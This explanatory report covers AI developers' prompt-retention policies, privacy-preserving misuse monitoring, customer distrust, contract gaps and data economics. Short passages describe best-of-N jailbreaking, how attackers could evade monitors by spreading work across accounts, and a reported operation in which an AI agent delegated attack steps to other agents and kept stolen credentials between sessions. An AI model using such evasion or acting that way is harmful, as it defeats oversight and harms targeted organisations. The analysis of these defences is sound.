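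According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the stored conversations by default. If its software flags a conversation as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers can read it, and Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes all other conversations after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. It can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

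Keeping a prompt is different from training on it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* states that the company "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will."

Outsiders cannot check that statement, which is one reason customers value ZDR. ZDR also prevents a developer from losing the data to a hacker or handing it to a court. In 2025 a court hearing The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect ZDR customers because it had never kept their data.

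### Why one request is not enough

Anthropic's main argument for the rule is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. One example is *best-of-N jailbreaking*, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets past the filters. Suppose each version has a 1% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

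1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A filter that examines each version separately sees 300 unremarkable requests.

Other attacks consist of steps that look harmless individually. If each request is *L* times as likely to come from an attacker as from an ordinary user, and the requests are independent, then after *n* requests

odds of an attacker = original odds × Lⁿ

In a hypothetical example, one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker and *L* is 2. A single request raises the chance that an account is malicious to only one in 5,000, but after ten requests the chance is about 9%, and after 20 it is about 99%. Real requests from one user resemble each other, so the evidence would build up more slowly. Software that keeps no record of earlier requests starts from one in 10,000 every time.

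If a developer kept only the running score and discarded the text, an investigator could not read the requests behind a high score, and the developer could not apply a better detection method to past requests.

Real attacks do extend over several sessions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an Anthropic report on an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen passwords and other credentials from one session to the next.

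### Customers object

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models' reasoning with secret questions, also would not run its verified tests on Fable 5, because Anthropic would then have had a copy of the questions. Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that the retention rule would be unpopular and that the company could lose business if its rivals did not adopt something similar.

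The complaints broadened in July. Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, said on CNBC that companies were "livid" about paying for tokens that created no value while AI developers acquired their intellectual property. Semafor also quotes Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, as saying that companies needed the developers' products to stay competitive but were uncomfortable sending their intellectual property to a business that might try to replace them. Wilson himself was not worried about Anthropic and said he loved Fable 5.

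Syed Mohiuddin, Anthropic's head of healthcare, said it was "a fair question" why customers should trust a company that builds both models and applications. He said Anthropic was not trying to replace whole markets and pointed out that the coding companies Replit and Cursor had survived the launch of Claude Code.

Some of the critics have commercial reasons to encourage distrust. Palantir sells software that sits between a customer's data and an AI model, and that software is worth more if customers are afraid to deal with the model's developer directly. Two Stanford law students, Dinneen and Vagle (2026), report in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has also warned about the power of a few AI developers. Microsoft sells its own AI products and access to Anthropic's.

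In September, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reported that large companies doing sensitive work had started to demand new guarantees, or to reduce or stop their use of models. Besides Palantir, it named the chip designer Nvidia and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton.

Palantir and Booz Allen may have had another reason besides fear for their secrets. Both work for the US military, and the Defense Department had decided to restrict its contractors from using Anthropic's technology. Holmes, Muppidi and colleagues reported in *Anthropic-Palantir Partnership at Risk After Pentagon Decision* that the decision could force Palantir to end a partnership through which government agencies used Claude.

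### Monitoring prompts that the developer does not hold

OpenAI responded first. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, promised to keep offering ZDR and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's rule on the same day. On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had designed with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks. EFS works as follows:

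1. The customer stores its prompts and Claude's answers in its own cloud account, and can encrypt them with its own keys.
2. Automated software examines a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as cyberattacks, work on biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials.
3. When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. The case contains no prompts or answers, so the team investigates in its own logs.

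OpenAI's system also looks for patterns across requests without showing the text to its staff. The biggest difference is who learns about a problem.

| | Anthropic's EFS | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the prompts are | The customer's cloud account | The customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's servers with encryption keys that the customer controls |
| Who receives an alert | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI sees only the type of activity and its severity |
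| When the developer's staff can read prompts | They cannot, if the customer chooses fully automated review | If the customer shares them, for example to appeal |
| Latest known status | Public beta in November 2026 | Tests with early customers in August 2026 |

(OpenAI makes one exception. US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps flagged images for its staff to check.)

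By late November EFS was available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, but not yet through Microsoft's. With Amazon Bedrock and Google's own service, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data stays in its environment. OpenAI planned to start its rollout and publish a technical paper in September, but does not appear to have announced either.

The default has not changed. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the 30-day rule to each new model in this class, most recently Fable 5.2 in November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that subscribers without an enterprise account are still under the June rule.

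Both systems still require software to read the prompts. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that a company's systems may be able to read data even if the company promises that its employees cannot. When that article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit or the exact criteria for flagging a conversation. Neither had explained whether a court could order access to logs on a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the developer.

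### What the developer can no longer see

These arrangements work well when the customer is the victim. If a criminal steals an employee's password, or an agent breaks into a database nobody asked it to touch, the customer wants to know and has the logs to investigate. But the customer's own staff now have to deal with the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

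They work badly if the customer is responsible for the misuse. Under EFS, the alert could go to the people planning an attack. OpenAI would at least learn that its software had detected, say, serious cyber activity, and could suspend the account. But if the customer replied that it was testing its own network, OpenAI could not check that claim without the customer's logs, and a dishonest customer could choose which logs to share.

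Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), thinks verification is the hard part. He considers the design feasible, since security teams have long worked with indirect signals, but says zero data retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer.

Keeping each customer's records in a separate account may also help an attacker who divides the work among several companies' accounts, because a monitor confined to one company's logs could not detect the activity in the others. Anthropic originally argued that it had to connect activity "across time and accounts".

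Some of the customers who most want zero data retention (ZDR) do the work that is closest to being dangerous. A vaccine developer's prompts about which mutations let a virus escape an antibody are among its most valuable secrets, and also the kind a biosecurity reviewer would most want to read. The same is true of a security company's prompts about unpatched flaws. For these customers, protecting data from training largely also means hiding it from outside oversight.

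Anthropic has already accepted some of this risk by allowing eligible customers to use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with ZDR for their own internal applications until EFS is ready for them. Its real-time filters still check each request, but Anthropic called those filters insufficient in June. It may reasonably think that a large bank is unlikely to plan a cyberattack. It also earns most of its revenue from businesses, and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

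### The mathematicians' complaint

A dispute over mathematics added to the suspicion in September, although it concerned training more than retention. There is a $1 million prize for determining whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that they can in three dimensions. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released closely related results the night before.

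*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on the problem for almost a year with the help of Claude and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. They had put all their unpublished drafts into Codex. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on their Codex sessions or had access to them. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data. He says he asked again about training and got no answer. He also says he does not know whether OpenAI used their data.

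OpenAI said in a public statement that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But it could not rule out that de-identified data derived from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Such data could still contain an idea for a proof, even with the mathematicians' names removed.

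OpenAI's promise to business customers may not have applied to the pair. If they used personal accounts and left the training setting on, OpenAI could have trained on their sessions without breaking its terms. Many academics could be in the same position.

Comparing the proofs does not settle the dispute. OpenAI says they differ significantly. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's solution to the full problem followed a similar method to the pair's, while OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck said the model had solved a related problem, on the Euler equations, by totally different means. Even a close resemblance would be weak evidence, because a model could have learned the general approach from the papers of two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years developing it.

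OpenAI may have needed only the rumour of a solution to find its own. It says that it started work on 1 September after hearing that someone had solved two of the prize problems. It then ran about 10,000 agents, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). They found the Navier–Stokes proof in about 88 hours, using about 130 billion output tokens. Willison compares this to computer security, where hearing that a flaw exists can be enough for someone to set AI agents to find it. A customer could lose a discovery this way even if the developer never stored any prompts.

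Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, found no evidence proving that the pair's private work had trained the model. Several kinds of evidence could show whether it did:

- **The accounts.** With the pair's permission, OpenAI could disclose whether their settings allowed training.
- **The dates.** Buckmaster and Alpöge made their breakthrough on 15 August. If OpenAI's last training data came from before then, the model cannot have learned the breakthrough from them, though it might have learned from earlier drafts.
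- **The training data.** An independent examiner could search it for distinctive passages from the drafts. The search would also have to cover summaries and AI-written rewordings, which an exact match would miss.
- **The agents' work.** They exchanged 2.7 million messages about the problem. These could show whether an agent developed the crucial idea step by step, took it from a published paper or produced it with no visible source.

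Retraining the model without the pair's sessions would be extremely expensive. An examiner could more cheaply test whether the model predicts the text of the unpublished drafts unusually well compared with similar mathematics it was not trained on. A positive result would suggest that the model had trained on the drafts, but would not show that they were necessary for the proof.

### What the contracts leave open

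Dinneen and Vagle argue that business contracts would not reliably stop a developer from learning a customer's trade and then competing with it. They do not claim that any developer is doing this. They write that a developer could secretly break or get around its contracts, or could wait until customers depended on its models and then openly demand their data.

OpenAI promises in its enterprise agreement that it "will not use Customer Content to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees. Anthropic's commercial terms bar it from training models on customer content. Dinneen and Vagle object that neither contract defines "develop or improve" or "train", and they list several uses that the wording might not cover. The table applies the ordinary meaning of the two promises to those uses, though a court might read them differently.

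| Use of a customer's prompts | OpenAI's promise | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Training the next general model | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| Training a classifier that detects misuse | Probably forbids it, if the classifier is part of the service | Probably forbids it, since a classifier is also a model |
| Writing a benchmark | Probably forbids it, if the benchmark guides a later model | Unclear |
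| Improving the standing instructions given to a model | Probably forbids it | Unclear |
| Studying aggregated patterns of use | Unclear | Unclear |

OpenAI's wording is therefore broader than Dinneen and Vagle suggest, at least for work that ends up in a product. Anthropic's wording is narrower, but a law firm could still object under the confidentiality clause to a benchmark copied from its prompts.

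Aggregated data is the most serious gap. Both contracts define customer content as roughly what the customer sends and what the model returns. Anthropic has published a method for removing identifying details from conversations and sorting them by type of use. A chart of the tasks that lawyers give Claude would fall outside the definition, because the customer didn't send it and the model didn't return it. The chart would contain little law, but Anthropic could use it to decide which legal product to build.

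The stated purpose of retention is also broad. Anthropic's June page, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, said the company kept prompts "for trust and safety purposes". The current version says "to support our safety work", which could include research as well as monitoring. It does not mention training, so customers have to rely on the commercial terms for how training is handled. Pogorelec reports a clearer rule for customers who adopt EFS: nobody uses the data to train models or classifiers.

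Dinneen and Vagle recommend that contracts list what a developer may do with data and forbid everything else, including uses that nobody has thought of yet. Such terms may become more important if developers adopt *continual learning*, in which a model's weights change during use. A developer could then train on a conversation without storing it, so ZDR would no longer guarantee that the model had learned nothing from it.

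Dinneen and Vagle also see the Fable 5 rule as a sign of what a developer with an unmatched model can impose. Less than three months later, after OpenAI had promised to keep zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic gave large customers a way around the rule. This fits their point that a developer has less power over customers when it has competitors at the frontier. Anthropic conceded less to smaller customers, who have less bargaining power.

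### Remedies in court

Even a perfectly written contract deters a developer only if it expects to lose more than it gains by breaking the contract. Suppose a breach would be worth $5 million to a developer, and the customer has a 1-in-20 chance of discovering it. Ignoring harm to its reputation, the developer would expect to lose money only if the damages exceeded $100 million. The chance of discovery could easily be lower, because only the developer knows what it trained on.

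Under trade secret law, a court can order a company to stop using stolen information or to delete it. The owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and its secrecy must give it economic value. A secret can lose its protection if the owner shares it with someone who has no duty to keep it confidential, although the confidentiality clause in Anthropic's terms should help prevent this.

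The owner must also identify the specific secret. A drug company could point to one molecule's structure, but a law firm could not easily claim its lawyers' general way of working, as shown in millions of prompts, as a secret. If a model has learned the secret, deleting it from the weights is far harder than deleting a file. Dinneen and Vagle think a judge would be unlikely to order the destruction of an entire model, but might make the developer pay royalties.

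US antitrust law offers customers even less protection. It mainly prevents companies from excluding their rivals, and a developer that demands customers' data exploits them without necessarily excluding anyone. If the developer later enters a customer's market, it adds competition, which courts usually welcome. The customer would normally need to show a dangerous probability that the developer would monopolise that market.

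European law recognises exploitation of customers as an offence. Amazon promised to stop using sellers' private data in its own retail business after European regulators investigated the practice. But such cases can take years. The Digital Markets Act turned Amazon's promise into a rule, but the European Commission has left AI services off the list of services the Act covers.

### The Federal Trade Commission

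The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has an advantage over customers because it can demand a company's internal records before anyone has proved a breach. In January 2024 its staff warned that companies selling access to AI models could break the law by promising not to train on customers' data and then doing so, either directly or through a workaround. The staff also noted that the agency had made companies delete models built on unlawfully obtained data. In February they warned against quietly changing terms of service to permit new uses of data, such as AI training.

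These warnings did not create new rules, but the FTC can act against deceptive public statements as well as deceptive privacy policies. Anthropic's "never will" could therefore have legal weight even though it appeared in an announcement, and so could OpenAI's promise to ZDR customers.

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026).

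The request for privacy policies could bring promises about training into the inquiry, but nothing public suggests that the FTC has found that a developer broke one. The inquiry could also give developers a reason to keep more of their customers' prompts, to avoid criticism for missing an attack, and a reason to keep fewer, to avoid criticism over privacy.

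## What developers gain and what customers risk

Customers have mostly withheld the data that developers would find hardest to replace, and have shared data that developers can usually get from someone else.

| Case | What reached the developer | What the other side received | Use in training a general model | Could the developer get the skill elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in sharing with OpenAI and Anthropic | Datasets, graders, prompts, coding sessions | Discounts and free tokens from OpenAI; no stated payment from Anthropic | Allowed, but the effect is unknown | Easily, from hired experts and public code |
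| Harvey and Thomson Reuters | Lawyers' methods, feedback, test results | Custom models | Not confirmed | Fairly easily, from hired lawyers |
| Drug companies | Lessons from joint projects, tests on unpublished data | Help from the developers' scientists | Not confirmed | With difficulty, through laboratory work |
| Project Glasswing | Reports and working methods | Early access to Mythos, up to $100 million in credits | Not confirmed | Easily for flaws in code, less so for fraud |
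| Hired experts | Tasks, answers, rubrics | Hourly pay | Reported at OpenAI | Easily, because several suppliers compete |
| Purchased company records | Emails, code, procedures | $10 million for Spirit's archive | Planned | With difficulty |
| Prompts kept for 30 days | Copies of prompts and answers | Access to Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic denies it | Depends on the field |

### Why data is easy to share but hard to sell

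An accountant can spend an hour on only one client's books, but any number of companies can train a model on the same million images. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, call data "nonrival" for this reason and argue that society may gain a great deal when many firms use it. In the simplest version of their model, the data available to one firm is

D = [αx + (1 − α)x̃N] · Y

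Here *Y* is the firm's output, which generates data as customers use it, and *N* is the number of firms. The firm uses a share *x* of its own data and a share *x̃* of everyone else's, and *α* is the relative importance of its own data. Suppose there are ten firms and *α* is one half. If each firm uses only its own data, *D* is 0.5*Y*. If all firms share all their data, *D* is 5.5*Y*, or 11 times as much for a given output. Output per worker in the model is *D* to the power *η*. If *η* is 0.1, sharing raises every firm's output by about 30%, partly because higher output generates more data.

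Firms may still hoard their data for fear that a competitor will use it to replace them. Jones and Tonetti give the example of software that diagnoses skin cancer. It would work better if developers could train it on images from every hospital, but a single hospital may gain too little from selling its images to bother. They propose letting patients own the data and sell it to everyone who wants it. That would not help with a drug company's assay results, which no consumer produced.

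The companies with the most to gain from each other's data are often close competitors. *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (2026) explains that they serve similar customers and have to make nearly the same predictions, but that market share depends on how a firm performs relative to its competitors. Suppose two firms divide the market in proportion to how often their predictions are right. If one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, the better firm has 57% of the market. If sharing data raises both to 85%, the better firm's predictions improve but its share falls to 50%. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) therefore also considers arrangements in which firms share only part of their data, or different amounts. Similarly, the drug companies that pooled protein structures could keep their other results to themselves.

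Selling data raises another problem, which Arrow (1962) described in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. A buyer does not know what information is worth until it has the information, and by then it no longer needs to pay. Arrow suggested that buyers might instead offer the average value of similar information in the past.

Offering an average price for data can discourage owners of the best datasets from selling. Suppose half the datasets on offer are worth $2 million to a developer and half are worth $200,000. A developer that cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, $1.1 million. If owners of the better datasets want at least $1.5 million, they will not sell, and the developer will be able to buy only the $200,000 datasets. OpenAI's discount for shared fine-tuning data had a similar weakness because it did not depend on quality.

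A developer can partly get around this by training a small model on a sample. The owner of 55,000 measurements could hand over 2,000 without giving away the rest. But if a drug company's most valuable secret is that a promising approach fails in patients, it cannot share a sample of that secret without revealing the whole thing.

Arrow also noted that any buyer can reproduce information cheaply, which destroys the seller's monopoly. A developer can destroy that monopoly without sharing any files, because the seller's competitors can subscribe to the model trained on the data. The seller may therefore have to make most of its earnings from the data in the first sale.

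### Selling because someone else will

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows that people can also share too much data, although the points above suggest they would share too little. In its example, a platform wants to learn about two users with closely related data and values the information about each at 1. The first user values her privacy at ½, so she sells. Her data reveals nearly everything about the second user, who then has little left to protect and sells for almost nothing. Since the second user's data also reveals the first user's, the first user's price collapses too.

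If the users' data has a correlation of *ρ* and contains no noise, one user's data reveals a fraction *ρ²* of the information about the other. When the first user sells, the second, who values her privacy at *v*, will accept any price above

v(1 − ρ²)

With a correlation of 0.95, this is less than a tenth of *v*. The platform may therefore buy the data even when *v* is so high that the users lose far more than the platform gains. In the full model, competition between platforms does not solve the problem. Acemoglu and colleagues propose that an intermediary remove what each user's data reveals about other people before the platform receives the data.

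Companies worry more about competitors than about privacy, but as with privacy, one company's decision to sell its data can lower the price another will accept. Suppose a company would lose *L* if a general model learned everything in its dataset, and the model could learn a share *s* of that dataset from another company's data. The first company's lowest acceptable price is *L* if the other company refuses to sell, but (1 − *s*)*L* if it sells.

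In the first of two invented cases, companies A and B have data that overlaps by 95%. A would lose $1 million if a model learned the data, while B would lose only $60,000. A developer offers each $100,000. In the second, A and B are drug companies whose data overlaps by only 5%. Each would lose $80 million, partly because the developer might become a competitor, and the developer offers each $20 million. The table shows each company's payment minus its loss.

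| Who sells | Similar data: A | Similar data: B | Unique data: A | Unique data: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | −$900,000 | −$57,000 | −$60 million | −$4 million |
| Only B | −$950,000 | +$40,000 | −$4 million | −$60 million |
| Both | −$900,000 | +$40,000 | −$60 million | −$60 million |

B, which has similar data, is better off selling whether or not A sells. A knows this, so it sells too and loses $900,000 instead of $950,000. A would have accepted any price above $50,000, although it would have preferred that neither company sell. The developer pays $200,000 in total for data whose sale costs the two companies more than $1 million.

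If each drug company's data is unique, each does better by refusing to sell, whatever the other does. Even if B sold, A would want at least $76 million for its data.

Anthropic can ask for programming sessions without advertising any payment partly because one more company's sessions usually contain little that a model could not learn elsewhere. Much code is public, and many companies solve the same programming problems. A company that shares its sessions also helps improve a tool it uses. Cursor and Cognition, which train their own models on how people use their products, have more unusual data and a better reason to keep it to themselves.

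Drug data is closer to the second case, and The Information reported that many biotech companies are wary of handing theirs over. Pooling protein structures was different because each contributor got a better model in return.

### The developer's alternatives

A developer that needs a particular skill can usually start with the cheapest source, tasks that software can check, then move to hired experts at roughly $900 a task, and then to laboratory experiments.

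The cost of repeating those experiments limits what a developer should pay for existing results. If it could reproduce 55,000 measurements for $1,000 each, it would spend $55 million, less than the $76 million that drug company A would want. It would do better to use its own laboratory, provided it could wait. If half of A's $80 million loss came from the risk that the developer would compete with it, a credible promise not to compete would reduce A's lowest price to $38 million, and the two could make a deal. A developer that starts its own drug programmes therefore raises the price it must pay for drug companies' data.

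A developer can repeat a toxicity test, but it cannot replace data from following the same patients for ten years at any reasonable price. It could also learn something from its own drug programmes that it could not buy as a dataset. Anthropic says the best way to find the bottlenecks in drug development is to "get deeply involved in real drug programs" (Udinmwen, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*).

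Using customers' data without permission would look cheaper than any of these, but it could cost a developer a great deal of revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. If customers discovered secret training and Anthropic lost a tenth of that revenue for one quarter, it would lose $1.68 billion in sales. With a 1-in-20 chance of discovery, the expected loss is $84 million in sales. Even if only 25% of those sales would have been profit, the expected loss of profit is $21 million, well above the $5 million gain in the earlier example of a breach. Fear of losing customers may therefore deter a developer even when it does not expect to lose in court.

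This works only if customers are willing to leave. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) points out that a company's staff gradually learn where a particular model is strong, how it fails and how to adapt it. They would have to relearn much of this with a competitor's model. Open models give a company more control, but Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, notes that running them takes more expertise and can mean doing without the best coding or financial tools.

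The reaction to Anthropic's 30-day retention rule shows how hard customers' behavior is to predict. An adviser to companies adopting AI told Forlini that "the industry at large totally rejected it", yet Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the following quarter. Mowshowitz considers that growth disappointing and lists the retention rule among the reasons, along with some unpopular models and stronger competition from OpenAI. Nobody has separated these effects. Customers were also reacting to the storage of their data, not to proof that Anthropic had trained on it.

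### Engineers who work with customers

AI developers increasingly send *forward-deployed engineers* to build AI systems alongside a customer's own staff. Writing in *AI* and drawing on The Wall Street Journal, Parekh (2026) describes Ode, a separate company that Anthropic formed with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman. Ode has about 160 senior engineers and is part of a $1.5 billion joint venture. It will serve companies the investment firms own, but plans to sell far more widely. OpenAI has a $4 billion venture with another investment firm, TPG.

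Anthropic has also set aside $100 million to train more than 10,000 of these engineers by 2027 (Hale, 2026, *Anthropic earmarks $100 million to train over 10,000 AI engineers*). That is less than $10,000 per engineer, which would cover training but not salaries.

These engineers learn things that rarely appear in a customer's files. An engineer who spends six months automating loan reviews at a bank learns which documents the loan officers distrust, which exceptions they allow and where the model goes wrong. Even if she takes no bank records with her, she knows which tasks a developer should buy to improve its model.

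An engineer's general experience could be worth more to a developer than the discounts OpenAI offered for whole datasets. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer pays $900 for each expert-written task, and only 40% of the tasks teach the model anything useful without the engineer's advice. The developer would have to buy 2,000 tasks, for $1.8 million, to get 800 useful ones. If her advice raised the useful share to 80%, the developer would need only 1,000 tasks and would save $900,000.

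Contracts do little to stop engineers from reusing what they learn from customers' data. Jones and Tonetti distinguish data, which a company can encrypt and monitor, from ideas, which spread as engineers change jobs. Arrow likewise thought legal rights could give only partial protection, because it is so hard to define a piece of information and distinguish it from similar ones. A bank that bans engineers from copying its loan files can hardly stop them from remembering that models misread a certain kind of bank statement.

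A customer can still negotiate some protection, such as ownership of any tests and graders the engineers build and a waiting period before the same people work for a competitor or on a competing product. The engineers would still keep what they learned, but the developer would not get the most reusable material. If the customer hires a separate company such as Ode, whose contracts are not public, it should also find out what that company may pass on to Anthropic.

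Customers who cannot get a model to work will not buy many tokens, which gives developers a simple reason to send engineers to help them. Some executives suspect that developers send the engineers to gather intelligence on customers, but there is no public evidence of this.

### Will developers compete with their customers?

In some markets, AI developers already compete with their customers and partners. Rieger, managing editor of the news site BetaKit, wrote in July 2026 that the design software company Figma was reportedly blindsided when Anthropic, its partner on AI tools, launched Claude Design. Anthropic's legal tools compete with those of Harvey, which uses Claude. In drug development, Anthropic began selling Claude for Life Sciences in October 2025, according to Ellis-Taitt, and announced its own drug programmes eight months later. Rieger adds that Anthropic was promoting Sanofi and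 Novo Nordisk as customers when it made that announcement.

Forlini reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella told companies "you essentially pay for intelligence twice", once with money and once with knowledge. Like Palantir, Microsoft has its own products to sell, and Rieger notes that two investors who gave similar warnings, David Sacks and Chamath Palihapitiya, have interests in Anthropic's competitors. These interests are a reason to check the critics' claims, but the product launches did happen.

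Developers can also compete with customers without learning their secrets. They know which products use their models heavily, and they control who can use the models. In 2025 Anthropic, which was selling its own coding tool, cut back access to Claude for Windsurf, a coding startup that OpenAI was negotiating to buy. A ban on training on Windsurf's data would not have prevented this.

So far, developers have mainly competed with companies that sell software. Replacing the businesses that use this software would be much harder. A law firm has to take responsibility for its advice and avoid conflicts between clients, and most US states do not let non-lawyers own law firms. A drug company has to run trials that take years. Anthropic could afford to buy companies in some industries, since Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, but it has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing.

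Anthropic's Syed Mohiuddin said the company wants to "elevate the floor of what's possible", according to Semafor. Developers have a sound commercial reason to serve an industry instead of replacing it. In the model in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), two competing companies build products on the same developer's model, and the developer earns money every time a consumer uses either product, so it profits whichever company wins. If it entered the market itself, it would have to beat both companies while trying to keep them as customers.

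Suppose a developer makes $500 million a year in profit from selling to an industry and could make $300 million by competing in it. Competing would increase its total profit only if it kept more than 40% of the original $500 million, and that ignores customers in other industries who might leave for fear of being next. The calculation changes when entry costs little or offends few customers. Anthropic could launch a legal plugin fairly cheaply, and its own drug programmes target diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable. Its behaviour so far fits the argument that serving large industries is usually more profitable than replacing them.

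That argument would weaken if selling access to models became less profitable. Semafor reports that open models are quickly catching up at a fraction of the cost. If competition from them cut the developer's $500 million profit to $200 million, the developer would gain by entering the industry even if every customer there left. Better models could also let it do more of the industry's work with fewer people, which would raise the $300 million it could make by entering. A drug company that licenses its data now is therefore also betting that the developer will still find selling access more profitable than entering the industry in five or ten years, when the model may still contain what it learned from that data.

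## Whether capability oversight should track expert data

None of the main AI laws in the EU and the United States requires a developer to notify a regulator when it acquires a hazardous biological dataset. The laws rely on vague public summaries of training data and on assessments of what a model can do. Testing is the more important safeguard, because it can detect a dangerous ability wherever the model learned it. But a confidential record of any training data containing laboratory measurements on dangerous viruses would show testers what to look for and be little burden to keep.

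### What current rules reveal

| Rule | What it reveals about the source of expert data | What triggers a new disclosure or evaluation | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU training-data summary | Whether the developer licensed private data, and whether it was text, images or another type | Further training, with updates every six months or sooner after a significant change | Not covered |
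| EU Code of Practice | Broad categories, which regulators can request | Points the developer sets in advance, such as an amount of computing | Covered during development if the model is meant for the EU market |
| California's AB 2013 | Sources or owners, in a "high-level summary" | A new system or a substantial modification, including by fine-tuning | Not covered |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing | Release of a new or "substantially modified" model | Confidential risk summaries to the state, normally every three months |
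| New York's RAISE Act | Nothing | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Nothing | Same as SB 53, plus an annual audit from 2028 | Same as SB 53 |

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form, which covers all stages of training. A developer that licensed a virology laboratory's unpublished records would tick "yes" for licensed data and "text" for its type, as it would for a newspaper archive. The Commission requires so little detail here because the owners of licensed data already know about the deal. That makes sense for copyright, but a biosecurity official could not tell from these answers that the model was trained on virology data.

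Developers have to disclose slightly more about data they get in other ways. They have to describe data that hired people labelled, and state whether they trained on users' prompts. A developer that bought a private dataset from a broker, without a licence from the owner, has to name it only if the purchase is publicly known, and otherwise describes it in general terms. The form excludes data that customers use to fine-tune models for specific purposes. It gives the total amount of text only as one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. Adding a billion tokens of virology to a typical training set would therefore not change the range reported.

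Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models commit to assessing severe risks, including biological weapons, throughout development. A developer could choose to run some of its tests when it receives a virology dataset, but the Code does not require this.

On paper, AB 2013 requires the most disclosure of these rules. Developers must post the sources or owners of their datasets and whether they purchased or licensed them, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*). But *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), from the law firm Goodwin, reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named any datasets. Both listed categories, such as non-public data from third-party partners. The law asks for a "high-level summary" without saying how detailed it must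 be.

AB 2013 also defines training to include testing and validation, so even if OpenAI had listed Dyno's unpublished RNA sequences, a reader could not have told whether the model had learned from them or only been tested on them. The law applies to systems for the public and exempts those whose sole purpose is security. It may therefore not cover GPT-Rosalind and the special cybersecurity models, which OpenAI sells only to approved customers.

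The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) concerns capability instead. It requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Developers must summarise their assessments whenever they release a new or substantially modified model. Each developer explains in its framework how it decides which modifications are substantial.

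Under SB 53, information does not count towards catastrophic risk if people can already get it in a substantially similar form from a public source. If a model repeats a published laboratory method, that method would not count, but an unpublished one could. Private expert data is therefore more likely than public text to create the risk the law describes, yet developers do not have to report whether they have such data.

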